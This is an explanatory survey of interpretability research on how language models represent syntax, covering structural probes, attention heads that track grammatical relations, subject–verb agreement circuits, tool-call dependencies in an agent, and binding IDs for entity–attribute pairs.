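A single UUAS for each layer doesn't show which edges appear first. *Derivational Probing* separates the edges between the main verb and its direct dependents from those inside the subject, the object and other phrases. In "The concert caused a major stir", the edges from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" are in the first group, and the edges from "stir" to "a" and "major" are in the second.

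For each group of edges, the study computes an expected layer, a measure that earlier research had used for broader linguistic tasks:

$$E[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

$S(\ell)$ is the UUAS for that group when the probe reads a weighted average of layers 0 to $\ell$. Suppose that in a three-layer model, $S$ is 30% at layer 0 (the embeddings), 50% at layer 1, and 80% at layers 2 and 3. The expected layer is $(20\cdot 1 + 30\cdot 2)/50 = 1.6$. The 30% from the embeddings does not count, so the expected layer describes only where the improvement happens.

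The study trained and tested these probes on 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences annotated by an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, the clause skeleton had a higher expected layer than the phrases in every type of sentence. BERT thus seems to build phrases first and then connect them to the verb. In GPT-2, the phrases and skeleton had similar expected layers, so not all transformers follow this order. The method also suits GPT-2 less well, because a causally masked model develops its analysis from word to word as well as from layer to layer.

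The distance between words may explain part of the order in BERT. Words inside a phrase are usually close together, while a verb can be far from the head of its subject or object, and probes detect links between nearby words more easily. Comparing phrase edges and skeleton edges of the same length would help separate the effect of distance from the effect of edge type.

*Derivational Probing* also compared sentences in which BERT preferred the right verb form with sentences in which it preferred the wrong one. The clause skeleton tended to appear earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's. In the two BERT-large examples illustrated, the subject aligned with the verb around layer 5 in the success and around layer 12 in the failure. The study suggests that BERT can make errors when it connects the subject to the verb before or after the best range of layers.

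The evidence for this is weak. BERT-base failed on only 16 of the 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17, and the difference goes in opposite directions in the two models. In both failures that the paper illustrates, such as "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", the two nouns before the verb are plural. Mistaking "architects" for the subject would still give the right verb form, so linking the verb to the wrong noun doesn't explain these errors. The study also didn't test whether changing the timing would change the errors.

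### Labelled links and misleading neighbours

The structural probe's tree doesn't distinguish subjects from objects. The polar probe, which Diego-Simón and others introduced in 2024, also uses the angle of the vector between two words. Distance shows whether the words are linked, while the angle shows the type of relation and which word governs the other. After the linear map, the vectors from verbs to their subjects should therefore point in roughly one direction, and the vectors from verbs to their objects in another.

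Diego-Simón and colleagues later tested both probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They trained the probes on ordinary web text and then added 80,000 artificial sentences, so that they could vary one property at a time. Three results stand out:

- Distance in the text matters most. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where only adverbs separate the subject from the verb, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.
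- Depth in the tree also matters. For links ten levels down, the probes did no better than the raw distances between hidden states.
- A single prepositional phrase can mislead the probes. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked "moves" to "cat" as well as "mouse", and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones.

The polar probe made more mistakes when both nouns matched the verb in number, as in this example, than when only the subject did. Ungrammatical verb forms also increased errors. The problem was somewhat smaller in BERT, whose attention runs in both directions.

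These results are less favourable than the early demonstrations. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language introduction to Hewitt and Manning's method, showed four sentences with increasing numbers of misleading nouns. BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together in all four. The introduction called the example a visualization and left a full study for later.

Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour links between nearby words. The model might encode trees along a curved surface that no linear map can flatten. Or the model may not represent the tree accurately. The last explanation can't account for everything, since BERT-large predicted the right verb form in nearly all the sentences with a prepositional phrase in *Derivational Probing*, far more reliably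 than the probes found the subject.

### Structure that the annotations leave out

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. In every model, UUAS rose from the embedding layer to a plateau in the middle of the network, then declined moderately towards the end. Peak UUAS ranged from 56% to 67%.

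These peaks are well below the 82.5% for BERT-large in 2019, but they don't show that newer models represent grammar less well, because Chen and Chin used web text instead of newspaper articles and a different annotation scheme. The causal mask may also lower the scores. In "Senators avoid spicy dishes", a causal model's vector for "spicy" can't depend on "dishes", which comes later. To match the tree, the model would have to place "spicy" two edges from "avoid" in anticipation of a noun, whereas BERT can use "dishes" when it computes the vector for "spicy".

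The main experiment in the paper tests for structure that the annotated trees do not contain. It compares questions such as these:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

The annotation puts the second pronoun one edge from the last verb in all three types of question. In all 13 models, however, the probe distance between the two words differed across the types at most layers. It was longer in the "expect" questions than in the "see" questions, and shorter in the "think" questions than in the "see" questions. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a typical distance of 2 to 3.

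The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. Chen and Chin suggest an explanation from the linguistic theory of phases, in which sentences are built in units and a clause like "he ate" is a complete unit. Agreement between "he" and "ate" could also bring the two words closer together. To rule out agreement as the cause, they patched the hidden state at the main verb, replacing the state for "expect" with the state for "think" or the reverse, and left the words of the sentence unchanged. The theory predicts that a swap in one direction moves the pronoun closer to the last verb and further from "what", and that a swap in the other direction does the opposite. Eight of the 13 models showed the predicted changes in both directions.

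The main verb therefore affects how the model arranges the words in the rest of the sentence, even though the annotated distances stay the same. A probe distance that differs from the tree distance is not always an error, and a UUAS based on one annotation scheme can miss some grammatical structure that a model represents.

### Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

*Schrödinger's tree*, a 2022 paper on syntax in language models, distinguishes studying representations from studying behaviour. Probes examine hidden states, while behavioural tests examine the probabilities a model gives its outputs. If a model's grammar were based on the trees that probes find, the two kinds of evidence should agree.

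Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They trained three kinds of probe on newspaper text, selected layers that worked well there, and applied the probes to BLiMP's acceptable sentences. They then fitted a line across the models:

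$$\text{accuracy on BLiMP} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{UUAS}$$

For the structural probe, $\beta_1$ was 0.133, so a UUAS 10 points higher predicted a BLiMP score 1.3 points higher. This slope was not statistically significant ($p = 0.117$), and UUAS explained about 5% of the variation between models. For a probe that predicts each word's governor directly, the slope was zero.

When Agarwal and colleagues examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relation between probe scores and accuracy for only one, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence. They had also trained a control probe on distances between older word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and its scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. A single correlation between a probe and one grammatical phenomenon is therefore weak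 evidence that they are connected.

UUAS averages over whole trees, so for four of the hardest sets, two of them on subject–verb agreement, they also checked whether the probe found the one edge that matters. In three of the four, for most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses match. UUAS was also rarely higher for the sentences that models got right. At least five models showed a significant difference in only 8 of the 67 sets.

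Chen and Chin's patching experiment shows that changing one hidden state alters the grammatical structure in later ones, so the representation has effects inside the model. They leave open whether the model's behaviour relies on it. The experiment answers the suggestion that such structure is just a side effect of training the probe, but it doesn't restore UUAS as a measure of grammatical ability.

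The negative result also has limits. Comparing models shows whether those with higher probe scores are better at grammar, but not whether any one model uses its tree. If all 32 models represented the relevant links well enough, their BLiMP scores could differ for other reasons, such as how well they handle irregular forms. The edge-by-edge test avoids this problem, but probes often miss the subject in sentences where the model gets the verb right, so a mismatch may be the probe's mistake.

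The probe and the model may also use different positions. The probe compares the subject's hidden state with the verb's, after the model has read the verb, but a left-to-right model has to choose the verb one position earlier. An attention head can move the subject's grammatical number to that earlier position, as pythia-1b's agreement head does, even if the vectors for "keys" and "are" aren't the right distance apart.

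Agarwal and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which erasing the information found by a probe sometimes changed behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not consistent across models or probes. Intervening on the attention heads that carry agreement tests more directly whether a model uses such information. The 32-model study gives good reason not to treat a high UUAS, or the layer where it peaks, as evidence of how a model chooses its words.

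### Dependencies between tool calls

Researchers can use the same kind of probe to look for links between units much larger than words. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent calls tools to do things like look up a user or retrieve an order, and later calls often need information that earlier ones returned. If one call returns a user ID and a later call includes it, there is an edge from the earlier call to the later one. Some calls use information from several earlier calls, so the edges form a directed graph rather than a tree.

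Sun and Kazakov identified these edges automatically by looking for matching text of at least four characters. They found 286 linked pairs among 1,129 in 105 conversations. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the end of each pair of calls and tested it on unseen conversations. Its AUROC was 0.869, compared with an average of 0.491 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

Shuffled labels are an easy control to beat, because the order of the calls already reveals a lot. An agent usually looks up the user before the order, whatever the hidden states contain. The more informative comparison is with baselines that never read a hidden state:

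| Baseline | AUROC | Added by hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls and number of calls | 0.792 | 0.078 |
| Tool names and the distance between calls, with positions | 0.823 | 0.041 |
| Overlapping text and tool names, with positions | 0.830 | 0.039 |

The first margin is a case of conditional probing, with position as the baseline instead of the input embedding. All three margins are statistically reliable, but they are small compared with the gap between chance and 0.869. Adding hidden states from the same model with random weights gave no improvement over position alone, so the gain depends on training.

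A stricter definition of an edge, which compares typed values instead of matching text, gave a higher AUROC of 0.947 and a margin over position of 0.289. The margin therefore depends heavily on how researchers define a link, and it varies with the task. Sun and Kazakov also tested for indirect dependencies, in which one call depends on another through calls in between. In the shop conversations, the hidden states improved on position by 0.163. They added nothing measurable in a benchmark where the model plans all its calls at once, because the order of the calls alone gave an AUROC of 0.891 there.

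The probe scored 0.864 at layer 14 of 64 and peaked at 0.875 at layer 41. At the embedding layer it scored 0.205, which means it ranked the pairs mostly in the wrong order. Sun and Kazakov reverse this ranking and count the score as 0.795, but deciding to reverse it requires knowing the test answers, so the result is doubtful evidence that the embeddings already contain the links.

They also checked whether the probe was only following particular values. Replacing one ID with another valid ID barely changed the graph the probe recovered, whereas replacing a tool's result with an empty one clearly changed it. The comparison is not quite even, because an empty result is a larger disturbance and also forces the agent to change its plan. A second set of tests, which kept the later calls fixed, showed the same difference.

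Finally, they patched hidden states at the earlier of two tool calls, using 80 pairs of conversations that differed in one edge. The patch slightly shifted the probe's output at the later call, by 0.008 at layer 57, so information about the dependency travels between the two positions. The agent's next tool call did not change in any of the 80 cases.

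## Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

A structural probe must be trained on annotated trees to find links, but attention weights can be used directly because every head already spreads its attention over the words of the sentence. If a head at "dishes" attends mostly to "avoid", researchers can count that as a guess that "avoid" governs "dishes". In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) scored all 144 heads of the smaller BERT this way.

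### One relation per head

For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with annotated newspaper text. They tested attention from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent. BERT splits about 8% of these words into pieces, so they summed the weights to a word's pieces and averaged the weights from them.

Clark and colleagues compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which uses whichever single distance works best for the relation, because a head can score high on a relation that is easy to predict from position alone. For example, a particle such as "up" in "gave up" usually comes right after its verb, so always guessing the word to the left is correct in 91.4% of cases. BERT's best head for particles reaches 99.1%, only about 8 points better.

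In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, and ignored the direction of the links. The best of so many heads could score well by luck, so they also tested a BERT with random weights. The best heads in the random model found 11% to 23% of the links, depending on the relation.

| Relation | Best head, Clark and colleagues | Best offset | Best head, Htut and colleagues | Best offset |
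|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% |
| Auxiliary and verb | 81.1% | 71.5% | 81.0% | 55.5% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% |

A direct object's verb is most often two words to its left, as in "avoid the dishes". Guessing that position is right only 40% of the time, while the best attention head is right more than twice as often. For adjectives, the heads are only slightly more accurate than guessing a fixed distance.

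No single head recovers the whole tree. The best one in Clark and colleagues' study finds the governor of 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Htut and colleagues built a complete tree from each head's weights and gave the algorithm the true root, but the results were not much better than a chain that links each word to the next.

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measures what share of each GPT-2 head's attention connects grammatically linked words. The measure excludes attention to the first token, which receives 57% of the total and seems to be where heads attend by default. The share was highest in the middle layers. But the head with the highest share, 42%, was in layer 4 and attends to the previous token. It scored well only because neighbouring tokens in the Wikipedia text used are grammatically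 linked 42% of the time.

### Simple rules that a fixed offset does not rule out

Later work has extended these 2019 results and made the tests stricter. McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, scored GPT-2 one relation at a time and found specialized heads there too. GPT-2's best head for direct objects was correct in 81.6% of cases, against 40.6% for the best offset.

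A head could also beat the offset baseline by attending from each noun to the nearest verb on its left. This shortcut would find many direct objects at varying distances without tracking which verb governs which noun. Neither BERT study compared individual heads with such a rule.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, one head put an average weight of 0.76 on that word. In a stricter test, they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", and the head attended mainly to "of". A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly", but it failed when the word settling the meaning was a verb. Several heads in a model with 410 million parameters passed both tests.

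### How much syntax a head could extract

Pimentel and colleagues approached the question from the other side, with their probe in the form of an attention head. They trained its query and key matrices to make the annotated tree as probable as possible. The probability of a tree $T$ is the product of the attention weights along its edges, divided by the sum of the same products over all possible trees:

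$$q(T) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in T} A_{ij}}{\sum_{T'} \prod_{(i,j)\in T'} A_{ij}}$$

The score in bits measures how much the hidden states improve on a probe of the same form that uses only the words' positions. This position-only probe is a stronger version of the fixed-offset baseline. BERT's layer 7 scores 28.0 bits, so the true tree is typically about $2^{28}$, or 270 million, times as probable as under the position-only probe. For comparison, a sentence of 15 words, the average length in the English data, has about $3 \times 10^{16}$ possible trees.

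Two related models gave similar results, with 27.7 bits for ALBERT and 25.5 for RoBERTa out of an estimated 31.2, but an untrained transformer did not. When Pimentel and colleagues forced the query and key matrices to be identical, as in a structural probe, which has only one matrix, the best result fell to 23 bits. A head can therefore extract more of the tree than such a probe suggests.

BERT's own heads don't do this individually, but they might divide the work. Clark and colleagues tested a combination of all the heads. With $A^{(k)}$ for the weights of head $k$, their probe gives the probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ as

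$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k A^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k A^{(k)}_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Training on annotated sentences sets only $w_k$ and $u_k$, which determine how much each head counts in each direction. In a second version, these numbers also depend on the two words, so that the probe can rely on the determiner head when one of the words is "the". This version uses word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

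| Input to the probe | Governors found |
|---|---|
| None, always the next word | 26% |
| Attention of a BERT with random layers, plus word vectors | 30% |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words | 58% |
| BERT's attention | 61% |
| BERT's attention, plus word vectors | 77% |

The heads together thus contain much more of the tree than any single head does. But the probe learned how to combine them from annotated trees, so the result doesn't show that BERT itself combines them this way.

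The table also suggests how much syntax a head could recover at the input layer, where it has only the words and their positions. Pimentel and colleagues found that most of the syntactic information is extractable in the middle layers, but they give exact figures only for each model's best layer. The closest available figure for the input layer is the 58% that Clark and colleagues obtained from fixed word vectors and distance. Words and distance therefore account for much of the score, and BERT's attention adds about 19 points. The comparison is rough because the two probes have different forms and GloVe's vectors are not BERT's own embeddings.

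### When the sentence is implausible

If the words themselves reveal so much, the specialized heads may respond to them as well as to grammar. McGee and Blank tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture."
- "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor."

In both sentences, the last word is the direct object of "showed" and is the same distance from it. The second sentence is odd but still grammatical. A head that responds only to grammar should link the last word to "showed" equally strongly in both.

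The researchers chose the best head for each of four relations in BERT and three in GPT-2, and tested each head on 50 pairs of plausible and implausible sentences. For six of the seven heads, attention between the linked words was weaker in the implausible sentences, even after the researchers accounted for word frequency. The exception was BERT's head for indirect objects.

Each implausible sentence also contained a lure, a word that fit the relation in meaning but not in grammar. In the example, the lure is "sculpture", since a guide is more likely to show a sculpture than to show a visitor. Attention involving the lure increased in four of the seven cases. In the implausible sentences, the direct-object heads of both models linked the verb more strongly to the lure than to the real object.

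An attention score can be the sum of several matches, as it is in Haiku's induction heads, so a lexical match between "showed" and "sculpture" can compete with a grammatical one. The lexical match may come from the input embeddings or from information added by earlier layers, and this experiment can't separate the two. In ordinary text the lexical and grammatical cues mostly agree, because people usually write about guides showing sculptures. A head's score on newspaper text may therefore overstate how well it tracks grammar without lexical cues.

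The implausible combinations are also rarer, so the heads may be reacting to how predictable the words are. McGee and Blank suggest a further test with sentences that are plausible but surprising, such as "The guide showed the visitor a cyanotype".

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) finds that probes do worse on relations whose governors include a wider variety of words, and that this effect is largely independent of distance. It conjectures that attention heads have trouble connecting a dependent to many different kinds of word.

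### Heads that carry the subject's number

None of this shows whether a model needs these heads to choose its words. The simplest way to test that is to block one connection and measure the effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained four tiny models, each with two layers and one head per layer, on sentences with subject–verb agreement. In three of them, blocking the second layer's connection between verb and subject reduced accuracy to about 50% (chance). The fourth model sent part of the information through the first layer, so blocking the connection in the second layer was not enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

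Larger models have many more routes. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2B on sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. They patched each head's output at the last position before the verb, and head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. The main agreement head in pythia-1b coincidentally has the same layer and head numbers.

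This head would be hard to find in an attention map because it attends broadly to the whole context, while a less important head in layer 17 focuses on the subject. One likely reason is that, by the middle layers, the subject's number has already spread to the positions of "that" and the verb inside the relative clause, so the head doesn't need to read it from the noun itself. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) also found that some heads attend from the verb to the subject, while others spread their attention widely or attend mostly to their own position.

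The output of Gemma's head varies mainly along one direction, which separates singular subjects from plural ones. A neuron in the MLP of the same layer responds to this direction, promoting forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and "is" and "has" when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction with English sentences, then added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. Gemma switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same, so the intervention changed the verb's number without generally disrupting Gemma's predictions.

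*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares agreement heads across languages, cautions that changing the subject in such patching can alter a verb's score even if both subjects take the same verb form. A head that matters in this test may therefore help predict the right word without encoding agreement itself.

The responsible head can also change during training. Yao and colleagues found that pythia-1b had learned agreement after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when it chose correctly in 99.0% of pairs. Two heads controlled the behaviour then, but a different one took over later. The set of neurons needed at the subject's position also shrank, although accuracy stayed high. Most of the important neurons stayed the same and began to act through the new head. A study of a finished model therefore shows one working arrangement, and the model may have used another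 earlier in training.

Feature-level studies describe the circuit in finer detail. According to Yao and colleagues, *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses fewer than 250 components to account for agreement in a small Pythia model and in Gemma 2 2B. They found their own circuit of 18 neurons and one head in pythia-1b using phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", but it also works for sentences with relative clauses and for examples from Wikipedia.

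### Where a French model finds the number

French allows a test in which grammatical number has to pass through a word that doesn't show it. In "les amis que j'ai rencontrés" ("the friends that I met"), the participle "rencontrés" is plural because "amis" is plural, but "que", which connects the clause to the noun, has the same form in the singular and the plural.

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, studied a 16-layer French model that gets this agreement right in over 93% of sentences. They first trained probes to predict the participle's number from the model's representations of other words. The probes were 94.4% accurate on the words from the noun up to the participle. On earlier words they were 59.4% accurate, below the 65% achieved by always predicting "singular". In one common six-word pattern they were almost perfect at every position,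 even on words whose own number differed from the participle's.

The probes suggest that the noun's number is encoded at every position between the noun and the participle. Li and colleagues tested which words the model relies on by blocking attention to some of them when the model computed the participle. The last column covers sentences with two attractors (misleading nouns).

| Blocked words | Accuracy, all sentences | Accuracy, two attractors |
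|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 71.4% |
| All between noun and participle except "que" and the auxiliary | 85.3% | 68.3% |
| The noun | 84.0% | 47.0% |
| "Que" | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| The noun and "que" | 76.6% | 27.2% |

In the hard sentences, the model relies mainly on the noun and "que", the same words that French grammar involves. Most other words also encode grammatical number, but the model can do almost as well without them.

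Blocking attention to "que" does more damage than blocking attention to the noun. The input embedding of "que" can't contain the noun's number, so attention in earlier layers must have brought it there. The same kind of relay occurs in pythia-1b, where the main agreement head gets part of the subject's number from the preposition. Blocking direct attention to the noun leaves this route open, which may be why accuracy falls so little in easy sentences.

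Each vector also stores the number more than once. A probe restricted to 90 of the 768 coordinates was 90.1% accurate, and one restricted to the other coordinates was 93.8% accurate. A probe's success with a particular set of coordinates is therefore little evidence that the model uses them to determine the number.

### Dividing the credit between attention and MLPs

Some studies try to measure how much attention and MLPs each contribute. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ten kinds of sentence transformation, such as turning "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher". They ablated one attention head or one MLP layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct token fell.

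They add up these drops and attribute 65% of the contribution to the MLPs and 35% to attention. They conclude that the model relies on its MLPs for syntactic transformations.

The shares measure how much the output depends on each component, not where the link originates. In the passive sentence, the model has to write "exams" after "The". That word comes from another position, so attention must have moved it there, no matter how large the MLPs' share is.

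MLPs can get most of the credit for a link that attention made. Suppose one head copies the subject's number to the last position as a signal of strength 1, and four later MLPs each double it, so that it ends at 16. Removing the head reduces the signal to 0, a drop of 16. Removing any one MLP leaves 8, a drop of 8. The drops add up to 48, and the four MLPs account for 32 of that, or 67%, although none of them could have copied the number from the subject's position.

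Gemma 2B comes close to this. Most of the direct contribution to the verb's score comes from MLPs in layers 13 to 16, but the neurons examined there respond to the grammatical number that the attention head wrote.

The usual weaknesses of ablation can also make attention's share look too small. Chen and colleagues removed heads one at a time but MLPs a whole layer at a time. Heads that duplicate each other may therefore appear to contribute almost nothing, while any general damage from removing an MLP counts towards the MLPs' 65%.

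They also report that the right token has almost no probability before layer 20 of 32. They measured this by applying the model's final output step to earlier layers, which shows when the answer takes the form of a likely next word. The model may settle the sentence structure before then. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found signs of this in translation, where patching a single head in layer 14 of Llama 3 8B shifted the model towards a different sentence structure. In mGPT, an older multilingual model, the effect was spread over more heads.

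## Storing which attribute belongs to which entity

An agreement head can carry "plural" to the verb without recording which noun it came from. But when a text describes several things of the same kind, the model needs to record which attribute belongs to which entity. Psychologists call this the binding problem. For example, "green square, blue circle" and "blue square, green circle" contain the same words, so a model that only registers which colours and shapes occur can't tell them apart. Here the square and the circle are the entities, and their colours are attributes.

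### Codes for pairs

Suppose that "green", "blue", "square" and "circle" each have a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Adding the four vectors gives (1, 1, 1, 1) for both "a green square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a green circle", so the sum doesn't show which color belongs to which shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys codes that avoid this problem.

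One of them is a shared tag. The model leaves each word at its own position and adds the same tag to words that belong together, for example 1 for one pair and 2 for the other. To find the square's colour, an attention head attends to the colour with the square's tag. This works only while the words stay at separate positions. If the model added everything into a single vector, both descriptions would again give the same total, because each contains the same four words and its tags sum to 6.

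A role-specific transformation can keep both pairs in one vector. Let $x$ be the square's colour and $y$ the circle's. The model multiplies each by a different matrix before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

For example, let green be (1, 0) and blue be (0, 1). The matrix $A$ copies a colour into the first two of four coordinates, and $B$ copies it into the last two.

| Code | Green square, blue circle | Blue square, green circle |
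|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Shared tags at separate positions | green 1, square 1, blue 2, circle 2 | blue 1, square 1, green 2, circle 2 |
| Square's colour, then circle's colour | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Wattenberg and Viégas note that each matrix in effect defines a slot, which later layers can read on its own. The slots in the example occupy different coordinates, but slots can also overlap. In a space with many dimensions, two random matrices map the same feature to nearly perpendicular directions. The dot product of $r$ with $A$ times "green" then shows whether the square is green, and the circle's color barely affects the result. The errors in this readout grow as the model adds more slots. Attention heads do something similar, since each OV circuit writes a transformed copy of what the head reads. However, the copies from different heads are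 not guaranteed to stay separate.

Another option is to multiply the vectors instead of adding them. The outer product $xy^\top$ of a colour and a shape has one entry for every combination, so "green square" gets its own entry. This turns $n$ coordinates into $n^2$, and earlier researchers studying such codes looked for ways to compress the result. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets attention as an approximate version of this algebra but reports no experiments. Finally, a word could store a pointer, the position of the word it belongs to.

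### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence for shared tags, which they call binding IDs. In their main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and is then asked for Bob's city. They combined names and countries freely, so the model can't know the pairs from training. They ran most of the tests on Meta's LLaMA-30B.

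They number the pairs from 0 and propose that the hidden states at the name $e$ and the country $a$ of pair $k$ have the form

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ represents the word and $b$ the binding ID. The name and the country share the number $k$, but the vectors that encode it for names and for countries can differ.

In one test, researchers replaced the hidden states for "France", in all layers, with those for a country from another text. Suppose Alice lives in the capital of France in the original text, and the other text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. After the swap, the model answers "Rome" when asked about Alice. The hidden states at "Italy" therefore link it to the first pair rather than to Carol specifically. When the researchers also replaced the hidden states for "Alice" with those for "Carol", the model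 answered correctly about Carol and more or less guessed about Alice.

A second test changes only the tag. The difference between the tags of the second and first countries is

$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt estimated $\Delta_A(1)$ from 500 samples, as the average difference between the hidden states of second and first countries. The countries vary at random, so the differences between them cancel out. Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the two tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok. Exchanging the names' tags instead should have the same effect, and exchanging both pairs of tags should restore the original pairs.

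| Tags exchanged | Original answer kept, first name | Second name | First name, random vectors | Second name, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – | – |
| Countries | 0% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| Names | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

A model choosing at random between the two countries would keep the original answer about half the time, so a score near zero means that it consistently switched to the other country. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

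The tags also transfer between tasks. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from the capitals task, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then added tag differences estimated on other texts. Differences from the same task restored accuracy to 88%, those from a task about favourite foods to 80%, and those from one about coloured shapes to 71%. Random vectors left accuracy at 31%. Differences from a task with whole biographies as attributes reached only 47%.

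The most informative source is a task with sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Using this source restored accuracy to 87%. All the names in these sentences come before the countries, so the tags can't simply mark words that are close together.

Some models also store pairs without binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task with the options before the question, one prompt lists "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and another has the two letters exchanged. Feng and Steinhardt copied the hidden states at "ative" and the space after it from one prompt to the other in Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model. This reversed almost all the answers. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so its binding ID would be the same, and the hidden states must contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. Wong and colleagues'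 patches also suggest it, since the whole vector after an option seemed to include its letter.

### Where the tag comes from

Attention must have brought in the information for the tag, because the tag depends on whether another pair came earlier in the text. The input embeddings can't supply this information, since "Alice" can be the first name in one text and the second in another, and LLaMA's embeddings don't include position. Feng and Steinhardt studied how hidden states store the pairs, not how the model constructs them, so they didn't identify the heads that write the tag.

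They tested whether the model finds the right country by its position. Because LLaMA uses rotary encoding, they could change where a hidden state appears to be without changing its contents. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names made almost no difference to the answers. Moving a country to a later position made it a more likely answer for both names.

This leaves open a simpler explanation, that the model could count names and countries separately, then match those with the same number, without connecting a country to its name while reading. This would work in these texts because the first country always belongs to the first name and the second to the second. The experiment doesn't rule this out because the researchers moved the hidden states after the model had computed them, so the states kept any record of order already stored in them.

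Later work suggests that the tag behaves like a count. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2-7B lists of seven objects and the boxes they were in, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, then asked what one of the boxes contained. They collected the hidden states at the box's name in the question and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers, such as layer 8, the hidden states lined up along one direction in the order the text had introduced the boxes.

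They then moved the hidden state of "Z" along this direction in equal steps. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps "map". The third step gave "map" again rather than the fourth object, "coat", but the fourth, fifth and sixth steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. The steps sometimes repeat or skip an object because each place in the order covers a range of values.

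Wattenberg and Viégas had noted that binding IDs might be effectively random vectors, since they only need to differ from one another. A line of increasing values is much more regular. Such a line also fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that mixtures of binding IDs still worked as IDs, and that the model confused IDs that were close together.

The direction tracks the order of the boxes in the list rather than the position of the token in the text. Dai and colleagues put filler phrases such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves every box to a later position but leaves the order unchanged. The direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

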